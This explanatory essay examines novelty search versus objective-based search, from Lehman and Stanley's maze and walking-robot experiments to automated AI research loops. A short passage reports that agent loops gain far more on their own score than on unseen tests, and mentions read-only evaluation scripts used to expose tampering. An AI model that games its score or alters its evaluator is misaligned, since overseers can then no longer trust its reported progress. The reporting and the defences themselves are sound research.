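# Fixed Objectives and Open-Ended Search in Scientific Discovery

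## What it means to search with or without a fixed objective

In computer science, to search is to look through possible solutions for one that is good enough. A program that schedules aircraft or designs an antenna does this, and a chemist looking for a drug can be seen as doing the same. Most search methods rely on an objective, which is a fixed goal with a measure of closeness to it, and they use that measure to decide which attempts to keep. Since 2008 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley have argued that for ambitious goals this measure is often a poor guide, and that a search which keeps whatever is new can get further. Their work belongs to the study of open-endedness, the capacity of a process to go on producing new and meaningful things without a final goal. The argument began with simulated robots, but Lehman and Stanley soon extended it to technology, mathematics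 and art. It now has practical importance because AI systems run hundreds of experiments and keep the ones that raise a score.

### A robot in a maze

The terms are easiest to learn from the maze experiment that started the argument. Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, simulated a robot that has 400 time steps to get from a starting point in a two-dimensional maze to a goal point. Six rangefinders measure the distance to the nearest obstacle in six directions, four more sensors work as a compass towards the goal, and two effectors turn and move the robot. A small neural network steers the robot, using a web of weighted connections to turn sensor readings into movements. An evolutionary algorithm develops this network by keeping a population of 250 networks, testing each in the maze, picking some as parents and making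 altered copies of them, with slightly different weights and occasionally an extra connection.

The search space is the set of everything a search could try. In the maze task, it is the set of possible networks, not the floor of the maze. Lehman and Stanley (2011) point out in *Abandoning Objectives* that the task "is not pathfinding"; the floor plan matters only because it determines where each network's robot ends up. The space has no upper limit, since the algorithm can always add another connection. Very different networks can leave the robot stuck in the same corner, and a tiny change to one weight may send it into another corridor. The idea also applies well beyond robots. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman describe painting a masterpiece as discovering it within the set of all possible images.

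In the version of the experiment with an objective, a robot's score is *f* = *b* − *d*, where *d* is its distance from the exit when time runs out and *b* is a constant, set to 300, that keeps the score positive. A robot that stops within five units of the exit counts as having solved the maze.

The experimenter wants this score to indicate which networks are on their way to becoming good navigators, but it measures distance. Distance is therefore a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing actually wanted. In an empty room, a network with a higher score is a better starting point, but in a room with walls it may not be. People who work with evolutionary algorithms have met this problem many times. Lehman et al. report in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that researchers often learn from what evolves that they asked for something far different from what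 they thought.

Suppose a corridor runs almost up to the exit and then stops at a wall. A network that drives the robot to the end of it finishes 40 units from the exit and scores 260. The corridor that leads out starts in the other direction, and a network that has learned only its first stretch finishes 90 units away and scores 210. Every small change to the first network lowers its score, so an algorithm that keeps only improvements will never leave this local optimum, even though far better networks exist elsewhere in the search space.

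One remedy is to use some attempts on candidates that do not look best. Exploitation means working close to what has scored well so far, while exploration means trying things whose value is still uncertain. The two compete because the number of trials is limited. Lehman and Stanley allowed 250,000 per search, and each one used to refine the best network is unavailable for testing an unusual one. Simulated annealing, one standard way to balance the two, accepts a candidate whose score is lower by Δ with probability exp(−Δ/*T*), where the "temperature" *T* falls as the search goes on. In the maze above, Δ is 50, so the algorithm would accept the step back about 37% of the time at *T* = 50 and less than 1% of the time at *T* = 10. This helps with a few dead ends, but Lehman and Stanley object that such methods are still guided by the score and will fail if local optima are everywhere.

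Their own proposal drops the score as a guide and rewards a robot for stopping somewhere that no earlier robot stopped. The search still has a goal, because the program checks whether each robot has reached the exit and ends when one has. It is not random either, since it selects strongly, but only for difference from earlier robots. When Lehman and Stanley write that search should abandon its objective, they mean that it should stop ranking unfinished attempts by how close they look to the goal.

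### The loop of a research agent

The same parts reappear in a research agent, an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and uses the results to choose its next step. The best-known example, *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), is a handful of files that let an AI coding agent improve the training of a small language model overnight. The agent reads instructions written by a human, edits the single file that holds the model and its training code, and trains the model for exactly five minutes, so it can run about twelve experiments an hour. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves, and otherwise discards it and tries something else. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of a validation text, so lower is better, and scores stay comparable when the agent changes the model's design.

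He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Diff*, give the general form of this kind of search. It has a pipeline *P* (the code that trains a model), a proposer (a language model that suggests an edit *e* and describes its purpose), an executor that runs the edited code and returns a score *m*, and an acceptance rule. Typically the rule keeps the edit when *m*(*P* + *e*) − *m*(*P*) > ε, where ε is a margin for noise and the score is signed so that higher is better. The search space is now the set of all programs the proposer could write.

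This is hill climbing, the simplest form of objective-based search. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites software for games that set each player's interest against the group's. The system deletes every rejected change from the disk, so the next proposal always builds on the best version so far. Similarly, the agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) tests one hypothesis at a time, compares the result with the current champion and records it in a log, which it must reread at the start of every session. A few loops leave a little room for exploration. In *TDAD* (2026), an agent improves a tool for preventing coding errors under a rule that rolls back losses but keeps ties, explicitly to allow exploration. The agent made 15 changes, of which the rule accepted four, and the share of test problems solved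 rose from 12% to 60%. The gains had mostly stopped by the fifth change. Each evaluation used between 5 and 25 problems, so a single problem could move the score by 4 to 20 points, which makes it hard to say how many of the later decisions reflected real differences.

If both made changes of the same size, such a loop should be more prone to getting stuck than the maze algorithm, which carries 250 networks forward at once. But what counts as a local optimum depends on how large a change the search can make. An evolutionary algorithm nudges a weight, whereas a language model can rewrite the whole training file after reading why the last ten attempts failed. Karpathy made roughly this reply when critics said that he had reinvented AutoML, the older practice of automating model design with random variation or evolutionary methods. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he called one earlier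 technique "totally useless by comparison" with a language model that writes arbitrary code and learns from its experiments. His reply shows that agents can take large steps, but experiments are needed to find out whether they do.

A loop of this kind also optimises its proxy heavily. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. He et al. ran loops of Karpathy's type on four language-model tasks for hundreds of iterations, and compared the score the agent saw and optimised with results on tests it never saw. By iteration 300, gains on the agent's score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as gains on the unseen tests. On the task of training a small model, prediction error fell by 0.142 on the loop's own measure but by 0.058 on outside text.

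Luck explains part of the gap. Every score contains some noise, so a rule that keeps whatever scores higher will keep some edits that were merely lucky, and these accumulate with each round. The outside tests also covered different material by design, so part of the gap may reflect improvements that were real but narrow. The distinction hardly matters to somebody who wanted a better language model, since either way the loop's measured progress was more than twice what carried over. Still, Kahn reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, and that the same 20 changes made a larger model, which the loop had never scored, train 11% faster.

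### What a program can check

A checkable target is a research goal for which a program, a formal proof checker or a held-out test can score success. Somebody must be able to write the test down before the search begins. The test must also take little time and compute, because the loop will run it hundreds of times, and the agent must not control it. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) includes this last requirement in its definition of the loop, in which agents read "evaluator-owned outcomes" and do not grade themselves. The TDAD group made its evaluation script read-only and stored a checksum to expose any tampering.

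A mathematical proof is the cleanest case. If the mathematician writes the theorem and the proof in a formal language such as Lean, a checker can verify every step without relying on anyone's taste. The only proxy is the formal statement, because a person still has to confirm that it expresses the intended theorem. But the checker only accepts or rejects, so a proof that lacks one difficult lemma fails, as does a page of nonsense. A theorem is therefore a checkable target, but it does not by itself provide an objective in the sense used above, because the verdict does not measure closeness. To guide a search towards a proof, someone has to add a measure of progress, such as the number of lemmas proved so far, and that measure is again a proxy.

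A benchmark score comes in degrees, so it can guide a search from the first attempt, but it almost never measures exactly what researchers want. For example, they may want a model that reasons well but measure the percentage of school mathematics problems it answers correctly. Extra conditions can sometimes make up for the difference. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) has agents make scientific software faster, subject to automated correctness checks. Without these checks, the fastest program would be one that computed nothing.

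Some questions, such as why neural networks generalise, meaning why they do well on examples they were not trained on, have no test that anyone can write in advance. A good answer would be an explanation, and part of finding it is working out what it should cover. Researchers can derive checkable problems from the question, such as finding a formula that predicts which of two trained networks will do better on new data, but a formula could do that perfectly without explaining why either network generalises.

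The trouble extends to judging untested ideas. In *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues (2025) survey attempts to have language models propose research, and treat a good idea as one that is both new and scientifically valuable. These two criteria are in tension, and the field has no standard metric for them, so assessment remains vague and subjective. A panel or another model can always rate an idea out of ten, but the rating will reflect any flaws in their judgment.

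### The dispute

In 2008, Lehman and Stanley introduced novelty search, an algorithm that rewards behaviour unlike any seen before and ignores the goal. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they generalised this into the hypothesis that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves", and pointed out that mathematics, art and technology advance without a single agreed goal. Their 2015 book extended the argument to human achievement in general. They never proposed abandoning objectives altogether. In the 2008 paper they recommended using an objective to refine a solution once novelty search has found a rough one, and in later papers they denied that novelty is a panacea.

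Optimising has since become easier. Karpathy claims, in a post that Kahn quotes, that a swarm of agents can optimise "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". If he is even half right, agents can immediately start working around the clock on any research problem with a score that is quick to compute, but not on problems without one. If Lehman and Stanley are also right, much of that work will lead to dead ends, and the neglected problems may include ones that would have been fruitful.

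How worried to be depends on three questions that need separate answers. First, does the argument hold for algorithms when they are tested against competent rivals in mazes that weren't designed to favor it? Second, does it hold for science, where many people have conflicting aims and can change a measure when it stops being useful? Third, if it holds even partly for science, which research problems should people delegate to agents, what score should they use, and is there any way to ask an agent to explore?

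## Why an ambitious objective can lead a search away from itself

The argument that Lehman and Stanley made in 2011, and that Stanley and Lehman extended in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, depends on the idea of a stepping stone, an intermediate discovery from which a search can reach a later one. It has four steps:

1. The stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely resemble the goal.
2. An objective rewards only resemblance to the goal, so a search that follows it throws most of the stepping stones away.
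3. The more ambitious the goal, the less the score reveals about which way to go.
4. A search that follows its score towards an ambitious goal will therefore usually stop at a local optimum.

Lehman and Stanley call such an objective deceptive, because improving the score leads the search away from the goal.

Their main evidence about resemblance comes from biology. Humans descend from something like a flatworm. A judge who graded ancient animals by their likeness to humans would have rejected it, even though humans still have its left-right symmetry. The blogger kingcnut gives a parallel from technology in *Review Essay*, a 2026 discussion of the book. Engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals. Decades later, ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, used more than 18,000 of them, but nobody trying to imagine a computer in 1900 would have started with radio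 receivers.

A finger trap shows on a small scale how selecting by score can discard stepping stones to a goal. Pulling your fingers apart seems like the direct way to free them, but it doesn't work. You have to push them together first, which looks like a step backwards.

An objective doesn't have to measure only resemblance to the goal, however. Researchers who evolve robot controllers often set a series of graded tasks, each building on the last. Lehman and Stanley answer that whoever designs the series must already know the stepping stones, and nobody knows them for an ambitious goal. I think they are right, but their answer implies that the problem is ignorance of the route rather than the use of an objective, since anyone who knows the route can write a good objective for it.

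People who run evolutionary algorithms have a rule of thumb that scores get less useful as goals get more ambitious, and Lehman and Stanley present it as such. In a typical case, a simulated two-legged robot earns points for distance travelled and learns to fall as far forward as it can. The conclusion above includes the word "usually" because Lehman and Stanley grant that remedies such as simulated annealing sometimes work, and they leave open whether any method that relies only on a sufficiently uninformative score can succeed.

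### A small worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a climber starts 6 units from a goal, measured in a straight line. One route reaches the goal through points 6, 8, 9, 7, 4 and 0 units away from it. The other is a dead end, with points 6, 4 and 2 units away. The routes share only the starting point, so there are eight points in all.

| Point | Straight-line distance to goal | True steps remaining |
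|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 5 |
| Route, one step on | 8 | 4 |
| Route, two steps on | 9 | 3 |
| Route, three steps on | 7 | 2 |
| Route, four steps on | 4 | 1 |
| Goal | 0 | 0 |
| Dead end, one step on | 4 | 6 |
| Dead end, last point | 2 | 7 |

A climber that accepts only moves that reduce its straight-line distance to the goal goes from 6 to 4 to 2 and stops. It is now at the point closest to the goal in a straight line, other than the goal itself, but the walk from there is longer than from any other point. To get out, it would have to accept four moves in a row that increase its straight-line distance, to 4, 6, 8 and 9.

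The correlation between straight-line distance and the true number of steps remaining measures how well distance works as a guide, and a perfect guide would score 1. The two columns have means of 5 and 3.5, and their correlation is 5/√(66 × 42), or about 0.1. Even this overstates how useful distance is, because it includes the goal, where both numbers are zero by definition. Over the seven points that a climber can occupy before reaching the goal, the correlation is about −0.46, so points that look closer tend to be more steps away.

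In the 1990s Jones and Forrest, in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, proposed a statistic of this kind for predicting which problems would be hard. A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that typically works on strings of 0s and 1s, and "fitness" is its word for the score. For each string they took the score *f* and the distance *d* to the best possible string, usually the number of positions at which the two differ, and computed

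*r* = Cov(*f*, *d*) / (σ*f* σ*d*).

Good scores should go with short distances, so a strongly negative *r* is a good sign. *Fitness Distance Correlation Analysis* (Altenberg, 1997) gives a rule for interpreting it. If *r* is −0.15 or below, the problem should be straightforward, and if it is 0.15 or above, the score should lead the search away from the best string. Between those values, *r* is inconclusive and a researcher has to examine a plot of the points. If we score the climber by minus its straight-line distance to the goal and count distance in true steps, *r* is about −0.1 over all eight points, which is inconclusive. Without the goal, *r* is 0.46, well above the 0.15 threshold for a misleading score.

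Altenberg built a problem for which the rule fails. A string's score falls as the number of switches between 0 and 1 along it rises, with an adjustment so that a plot of score against distance shows no pattern. Under the rule, this problem should be hard. But a genetic algorithm that used only crossover, which cuts two parent strings at the same place and swaps the ends, found the best 32-bit string in 93% of 200 runs, after testing about 4 in every 100,000 possible strings. When Altenberg measured distance in crossovers instead of differing positions, the correlation predicted the result correctly.

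So whether a score guides a search well depends on both the goal and the moves the search can make. This weakens the argument of Lehman and Stanley, who tend to blame the objective alone.

A more basic limit of the statistic is that Jones and Forrest's method applies to problems whose best solution is already known, so nobody can compute it for a cure or a theory that doesn't exist yet. Altenberg discusses an alternative, the proportion of offspring that score higher than their parents, which a researcher can measure while the search is running. But this proportion can also be high when the search is heading into a dead end, as it was for the climber, whose moves were both improvements.

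### Two definitions of deception

Lehman and Stanley trace the term "deceptive" to David Goldberg, who defined it in 1987 in terms of building blocks, short pieces of a solution that a genetic algorithm combines into longer ones. A problem is deceptive in his sense if the pieces that look best do not combine into the best whole.

Suppose a string of three bits scores 6 if it contains no 1s, 5 if it contains one, 0 if it contains two and 7 if it contains three. Strings that begin with 0 score 4 on average and strings that begin with 1 score 3, and the same is true for the other two positions. An algorithm that builds strings from the pieces with the highest average scores will arrive at 000 and miss 111, the best string. Anyone who knows the scores can work this out with arithmetic, without running a search. A deceptive problem like this one is not necessarily hard, since Jones and Forrest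 report that their statistic correctly classifies some deceptive problems as easy.

Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. This definition risks circularity, because if failure makes a problem deceptive, objective-based search fails on deceptive problems by definition. "Ambitious" carries the same risk, since in kingcnut's summary of the book, a goal that was easy to reach by a path we could see wouldn't be ambitious. Under these two definitions, the claim that "most ambitious objectives are deceptive" can hardly be false.

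They also offer a better formulation, in which a problem is deceptive if following the score upwards leads to a local optimum. This describes a mechanism that anyone can check in a small space like the climber's. Testing the larger hypothesis would also require a measure of ambition that doesn't depend on how the search turns out, such as the complexity of the target.

### Breeding pictures

The book's thesis appears in two versions that need different evidence. Stanley gave his university, UCF, a historical version, that our greatest achievements did not result from having them as the original objective. High Scalability's *How Do We Explain the Unreasonable Effectiveness of IT?* gives a causal version, that great achievements become less likely when people make them objectives. The historical version could be true simply because people can only aim at what they can imagine, and most of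 what they end up discovering is something nobody had imagined. Testing the causal version requires comparing searches for the same thing with and without an objective.

Visitors to the website Picbreeder bred pictures by looking at 15 images and picking one or more as parents of a new generation. Each image came from a small neural network that takes the coordinates of a point and returns its shade. The software altered these networks and gradually let them grow. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. The vast majority of possible networks draw shapeless blobs, but visitors found thousands of interesting images, including faces and butterflies.

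The site recorded the ancestry of every picture. One well-known image, a skull, appeared after 74 generations, and its ancestors look like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors chose those pictures because they liked them. People who arrived wanting to breed a particular image often found the site frustrating.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, used six Picbreeder images as targets. They kept the site's algorithm and type of network, but replaced the human visitor with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target, based on the shade of every pixel and the contrast between neighbouring pixels. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with 150 candidates per generation. Network size in the table is given as the number of functions (the network's nodes) and the number of connections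 between them. The averages cover only the runs that succeeded.

| Target | Successful runs of 20 | Generations as a target | Generations on Picbreeder | Network size as a target | Network size on Picbreeder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 14 | 3,774 | 1 | 19.5 and 23.4 | 6 and 5 |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 | 12 | 20.3 and 26.4 | 7 and 7 |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 | 12 | 18 and 24 | 10 and 16 |
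| Warp | 0 | – | 5 | – | 9 and 12 |
| Butterfly | 0 | – | 90 | – | 25 and 75 |
| Skull | 0 | – | 74 | – | 23 and 57 |

A failed run tested 4.5 million candidates, while the skull's whole line of descent on Picbreeder passed through about 1,100. We can also use the table to test the hypothesis about ambition without circularity. If we measure ambition by the size of the original network, the search reached only the two smallest targets with any regularity. The number of generations visitors needed is a worse predictor, since the warp took them only 5 and the search never reproduced it.

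A cruder or more sophisticated score might have worked better, but Woolley and Stanley did check that theirs was usable. When they supplied the right network for the simple pattern and left only its five connection weights to find, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a score that matched images more faithfully would do worse on the harder targets, because it would sooner reject the early ancestors of the eye, which look nothing like an eye. This is a good argument for the known route, but there may be other routes to an eye.

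A more serious problem is that Woolley and Stanley chose their targets from pictures that visitors had already found. Picbreeder produced the skull once, and they concede that even a human would find it virtually impossible to breed it again from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that an objective was a bad way to reach particular pictures, but not that a search without one could be expected to reach them. They reply that the real achievement is the steady supply of interesting pictures, whatever those are. They may be right, but that doesn't help someone who needs a particular picture. The comparison also changes two things at once, because dropping the target meant adding human judgment. Novelty search is a cleaner test because it involves no human and can run on the same maze or walking task as a search with an objective.

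### Two ways to draw the same skull

Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, can reproduce the skull. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained a network of that shape, starting from random weights, to match the picture, and the copy is effectively identical to the original. So a different method with a fixed objective reached a target that 20 evolutionary runs had failed to reach, as Altenberg's result would lead one to expect. But gradient descent failed on the original, unlayered network, and it had help with the layered one, whose shape came from a network that Picbreeder's visitors had already evolved.

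Each unit in these networks computes a value for every point of the image, so researchers can draw its output as a picture. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units handle the overall outline and features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing one weight may widen the mouth or make the skull wink. In the trained copy, the units form a patchwork, symmetry doesn't appear until the final output, and changing any weight merely distorts the picture. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's organisation a fractured entangled representation, meaning that the network stores a single idea in several disconnected pieces, and those pieces interfere with unrelated ones.

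They trace the difference to the order of discovery. The skull's ancestors became symmetric somewhere between generations 20 and 36, long before the skull appeared, and later changes built on that symmetry. Rewarding a network only for matching the final image does not encourage it to learn symmetry first. Woolley and Stanley's results fit this explanation, since even the successful runs on the two simplest targets produced networks two to four times as large as the originals.

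If this holds generally, pursuing an objective produces a poor starting point for whatever comes next, even when the search succeeds. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), a theoretical paper, restates the idea in causal terms: two representations can match on everything observed but differ once someone intervenes.

There is little evidence that the finding generalizes, though. Kumar and colleagues examined the skull and two other images, and they say that this is a toy domain and that they aren't claiming Picbreeder's method is superior. The lack of an objective isn't the only possible cause, since Picbreeder's networks also start small and grow, and its human visitors may like symmetry. A network trained on thousands of skulls might also learn that skulls are symmetric. For large language models, they rely mostly on inconsistent behaviour. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and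 erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, which could mean either that its representation is no longer fractured or that more training data hides the fracture.

### Goals that people did reach

Flatworms and vacuum tubes are limited as evidence because Stanley, Lehman and their readers picked such cases by starting from a success and looking backwards. Every ancestor looks unlike its descendant if it is distant enough. This method also misses the odd inventions that led nowhere and the goals that people set and then reached. Records of what research funders paid for and what resulted are a less selective sample.

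Some ambitious objectives have been achieved by pursuing them directly. The Manhattan Project set out to build an atomic bomb and did so within a few years. In May 1961, President Kennedy committed the United States to a moon landing before 1970, and Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold to predict a protein's folded shape from its amino acid sequence, and in a blind contest in 2020 many of its predictions came close to laboratory accuracy.

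The standard reply is that the stepping stones to Apollo were already in place. According to Kingcnut, the book accepts that modest objectives work all the time, and argues that engineers could break Apollo into solvable problems, which nobody could have done in 1865, when Jules Verne imagined firing people into space from a giant cannon. The economist John Kay makes a similar point in his 2021 review of Mariana Mazzucato's *Mission Economy*, noting that Apollo's goal was specific and limited and that the basic science was well understood. The history supports this reply. According to the National Park Service's *JFK and the Moonshot*, the Soviet Union had already sent probes to the moon and brought animals back alive from orbit before Kennedy took office. An article on moonshots in Communications of the ACM describes Apollo as the capstone of a series of huge American projects that included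 the Atlas and Minuteman missiles.

The Manhattan Project and AlphaFold also built on earlier work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split uranium in 1938, a few years before the Manhattan Project began. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that biologists had been filling since the 1970s for their own purposes, and it used attention, a technique other researchers had developed for machine translation.

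This explanation is convincing, but it is much less useful as a rule unless somebody can tell beforehand whether the stepping stones are in place. Otherwise, people can call the goal modest whenever a plan succeeds and ambitious whenever it fails. People still disagree about Apollo. The Japan Times' *Apollo 11's achievement still dazzles* (2019) calls Kennedy's goal impossible given the knowledge and technology of the time, and points out that the United States had sent up only one astronaut, on a 15-minute flight that didn't reach orbit. Part of the disagreement is about what has to be in place, since Kay means the basic science and grants that much of the technology was still missing. But NASA's planners had picked a lunar landing as their goal in 1959, so at least some people with technical knowledge thought it feasible in advance.

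A fair test would ask independent experts, before a project starts, to list the steps to the goal and mark those that someone has already done or knows how to do. If Stanley and Lehman are right, projects with few unsolved steps should succeed far more often than projects with many. The comparison would have to include failed projects. According to MathBlog, a weak source, most of the programmes that people have justified by pointing to the Manhattan Project, including the war on cancer and fusion power, did not repeat its success. Fusion would be hard for the experts to judge, because the hydrogen bomb had shown by the mid-1950s that the reaction worked, and the remaining steps might well have looked like engineering.

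## Novelty search and its experiments

Nobody can rerun the Apollo programme without its goal, but researchers can run a simulated search both with an objective and without one.

### The algorithm step by step

An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) develops the maze robot's network. Lehman and Stanley kept NEAT and replaced only the score.

Before the search starts, the experimenter chooses a behaviour characterisation, a description in numbers of what a candidate does. For the maze it consists of the coordinates of the point where the robot stops, so two robots that reach the same corner by different routes count as identical. Each network then steers a robot through the maze, and the program scores the result by how far it lies from others on record. The novelty of a behaviour *x* is its mean distance to its *k* nearest neighbours,

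ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, μ₁) + … + dist(*x*, μ*ₖ*)],

where μ₁ is the closest recorded behaviour, μ₂ the next closest, and so on. The record includes the current population and an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared. In the maze experiments *k* was 15.

Suppose the record holds four end points, (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (5,5), and *k* is 2. A robot that stops at (1,1) is 1 unit from both (1,0) and (0,1), so it scores 1.0. A robot that stops at (4,4) is 1.41 units from (5,5) and 5 units from the next closest point, so it scores about 3.2. These scores would be the same wherever the exit was. (The 2011 maze experiments used squared distances, which would give 1 and 13.5 here and leave the order unchanged.)

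A behaviour enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 2, the robot at (4,4) would enter and the robot at (1,1) would not. A second robot that stopped at (4,4) would then score only 0.7, because its two nearest neighbours would be 0 and 1.41 units away. The archive therefore discourages the population from drifting back to places it has visited. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* (Kistemaker and Whiteson, 2011) describes a threshold that rises by a fixed fraction when too many behaviours enter and falls when too few do.

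NEAT then uses novelty like any other score, and the highest-scoring networks become parents. Once the archive contains a few ways of running into walls, a network can score well only by getting past a wall. The program's check for a robot at the exit only ends the search and doesn't affect which networks reproduce. The robots keep their compass sensors in both versions of the experiment, so only selection is independent of the goal.

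Lehman and Stanley give two reasons why such a search should not wander forever. A vast number of networks produce the same end point, so there are far fewer behaviours to cover than networks. NEAT also tends to find simple behaviours before complicated ones, because it starts with small networks and adds to them gradually.

### Mazes and a walking robot

The 2011 experiments used two mazes. The medium maze has dead ends close to the exit, and the hard maze forces the search through places much further from the exit before the robot can get out. As a control, Lehman and Stanley also ran NEAT with random scores, except in the last two tests below.

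| Test | Novelty search | Objective | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, 40 runs each | 40 solved, 18,274 trials on average | 40 solved, 56,334 trials on average | 21 solved |
| Hard maze, 40 runs each | 39 solved | 3 solved | 4 solved |
| Hard maze with two walls removed, 100 runs each | 5 solved | 2 solved | – |
| Walking robot, 50 runs each | 4.04 m on average | 2.88 m on average | – |

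In the medium maze, objective-based search succeeded every time but took three times as long as novelty search. Its successful networks were also larger, with 67 connections on average against 25 for novelty search, much like the bloated networks that Woolley and Stanley got when they used a picture as a target. In the hard maze, objective-based search did no better than chance. (Lehman and Stanley give its number of successful runs as three in one passage and four in another, but this doesn't affect the comparison.)

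According to Lehman and Stanley, Jean-Baptiste Mouret replicated the maze result in 2009 with a different evolutionary algorithm. In his runs, novelty alone found a solution fastest, while a combination of novelty and closeness to the exit found more exact solutions.

The walking task was harder. A simulated two-legged robot had six joint movements to control and only two sensors, which registered whether each foot was touching the ground. It had 15 seconds to walk, and the trial ended early if it fell. The objective was the squared distance from the start. Novelty search instead compared robots by their positions at each second, 30 numbers in all, so two robots that ended at the same spot could still count as different.

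The best robot from novelty search walked 13.7 metres, compared with 6.8 metres for the best from objective-based search. About 80% of the novelty runs found a rhythmic gait, while more than 40% of the objective-based runs produced robots that took fewer than four steps. Distances varied more with novelty search (a standard deviation of 2.57 metres, compared with 1.04), so a few excellent walkers probably account for much of its lead in average distance.

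However, the experiment compared novelty search with a weak form of objective-based search. Researchers who evolve walking robots usually build in some help, such as enforced symmetry or an easier first stage, but Lehman and Stanley left this out to keep the problem hard. Novelty search also received more information, since it used the robot's position at every second while the objective used only the last one. They argue that adding the other positions to the objective would favour a particular style of walking. That is reasonable, but the experiment does not show how novelty search would do against a carefully built objective.

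### Two missing walls

Novelty search solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Lehman and Stanley then made an unenclosed version by removing two of the outer walls, so that robots could wander into the empty area outside. Novelty search solved this version in 5 of 100 runs and objective-based search solved it in 2 of 100, a difference that is not statistically significant.

With the walls in place, a robot soon has to learn to steer around obstacles to reach a new end point. Without them, it can go outside and stop slightly to the left of where the last robot stopped, earning a high novelty score without learning anything about the maze. Lehman and Stanley stress that objective-based search did no better. But removing two walls eliminated nearly all of novelty search's success, so the walls must have supplied much of the guidance that the objective failed to give.

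A search is less likely to reach the exit by chance in a larger space. The exit zone is a circle with a radius of 5 units, or about 79 square units. If a search spread its end points evenly over a closed maze of 200 by 200 units, about one in 500 would land in that zone. If robots could reach an area of 2,000 by 2,000 units, about one in 51,000 would. These sizes are invented for illustration, and a real search needs many more trials because its networks must first learn to move.

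*Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable* (2020) studies evolvability, meaning here how widely a network's mutated offspring differ in what they do, in both theory and experiment. In three simulated environments, it found that populations under novelty search soon covered the whole range of reachable outcomes, even when no single network's offspring could. Other variants of the search stayed in one part of the range. This is plausibly because parents whose offspring keep reaching familiar outcomes leave few descendants under novelty search.

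Novelty search relies on an archive of past behaviours, and the archive's size can matter. In the hard maze, Lehman and Stanley capped it at 250 entries and still solved the maze in all 40 runs. But *BR-NS* (2021) warns that a badly chosen limit leads to cycling, in which the search returns to behaviours it has dropped from the archive and never reaches new ones. It proposes a version that needs no archive.

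### Three hundred and sixty random mazes

Lehman and Stanley drew the first two mazes themselves, knowing that these would mislead objective-based search, which a sceptic could object to. In a second study from 2011, they therefore had a program generate 360 mazes by repeatedly dividing an empty area with walls and leaving one gap in each wall. They chose the start and exit at random, and measured difficulty by the length of the shortest path, which ranged from 10 to 100 steps. The candidates were now short programs built from commands such as "turn left" and "if there is a wall ahead". Each method had ten runs per maze, with 500 programs per generation and up to 600 generations.

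Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than objective-based search or random selection, and it benefited more from extra generations. This is the best evidence in its favour, because nobody picked the mazes to suit it. All three methods did worse as the paths got longer, and they reliably solved hardly any mazes with paths of more than 80 steps. The 200-step time limit may be part of the reason, since it leaves a robot little time for detours on a long path.

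If the argument about ambition is right, novelty search's lead should grow as the mazes get harder. Lehman and Stanley fitted a straight line to each method's success rate against path length and report that the intercepts differ significantly. This shows a lead, but a growing lead would require different slopes. They take the general decline in success on longer paths as tentative support for the idea that trying to reach a specific, distant goal from scratch may be futile. That may be true, but novelty search was also bad at reaching distant exits.

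### Who chooses the description

The most damaging objection is that the behaviour characterisation brings in knowledge of the goal. The goal in the maze experiment is to reach a particular location, and the experiment describes behaviour by its final location. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge this and say they chose the end point because reaching a certain location is what matters. They also said in 2008 that they weren't claiming novelty search was easier to set up than an objective.

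Kistemaker and Whiteson base their criteria for a good description on a candidate's potential, which they define as the probability, for each possible score, that its descendants will have that score after a given number of mutations. Two candidates with the same potential should have the same description, since exploring both wastes trials. If candidates with very different potential share a description, the search may discard the one that would lead to a solution.

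They tested this on a 100 by 100 grid, where a point starts at (0,0) and has to reach the opposite corner, (99,99). When the description included only the relevant point, a run took 63,440 trials on average. When it also included two points irrelevant to the task, 21 of 70 runs failed even after two million trials, and with three irrelevant points, 29 of 70 did.

They then folded the grid in half along the diagonal from start to goal, so that (10,40) and (40,10), which are equally far from the goal, had the same description. The average fell to 27,427 trials. Folding the grid along the other diagonal also halves the number of behaviours, but only 6 of 70 runs succeeded, because this fold gives the goal the same description as the starting corner. A point that arrives at the goal therefore counts as no more novel than one that has never moved.

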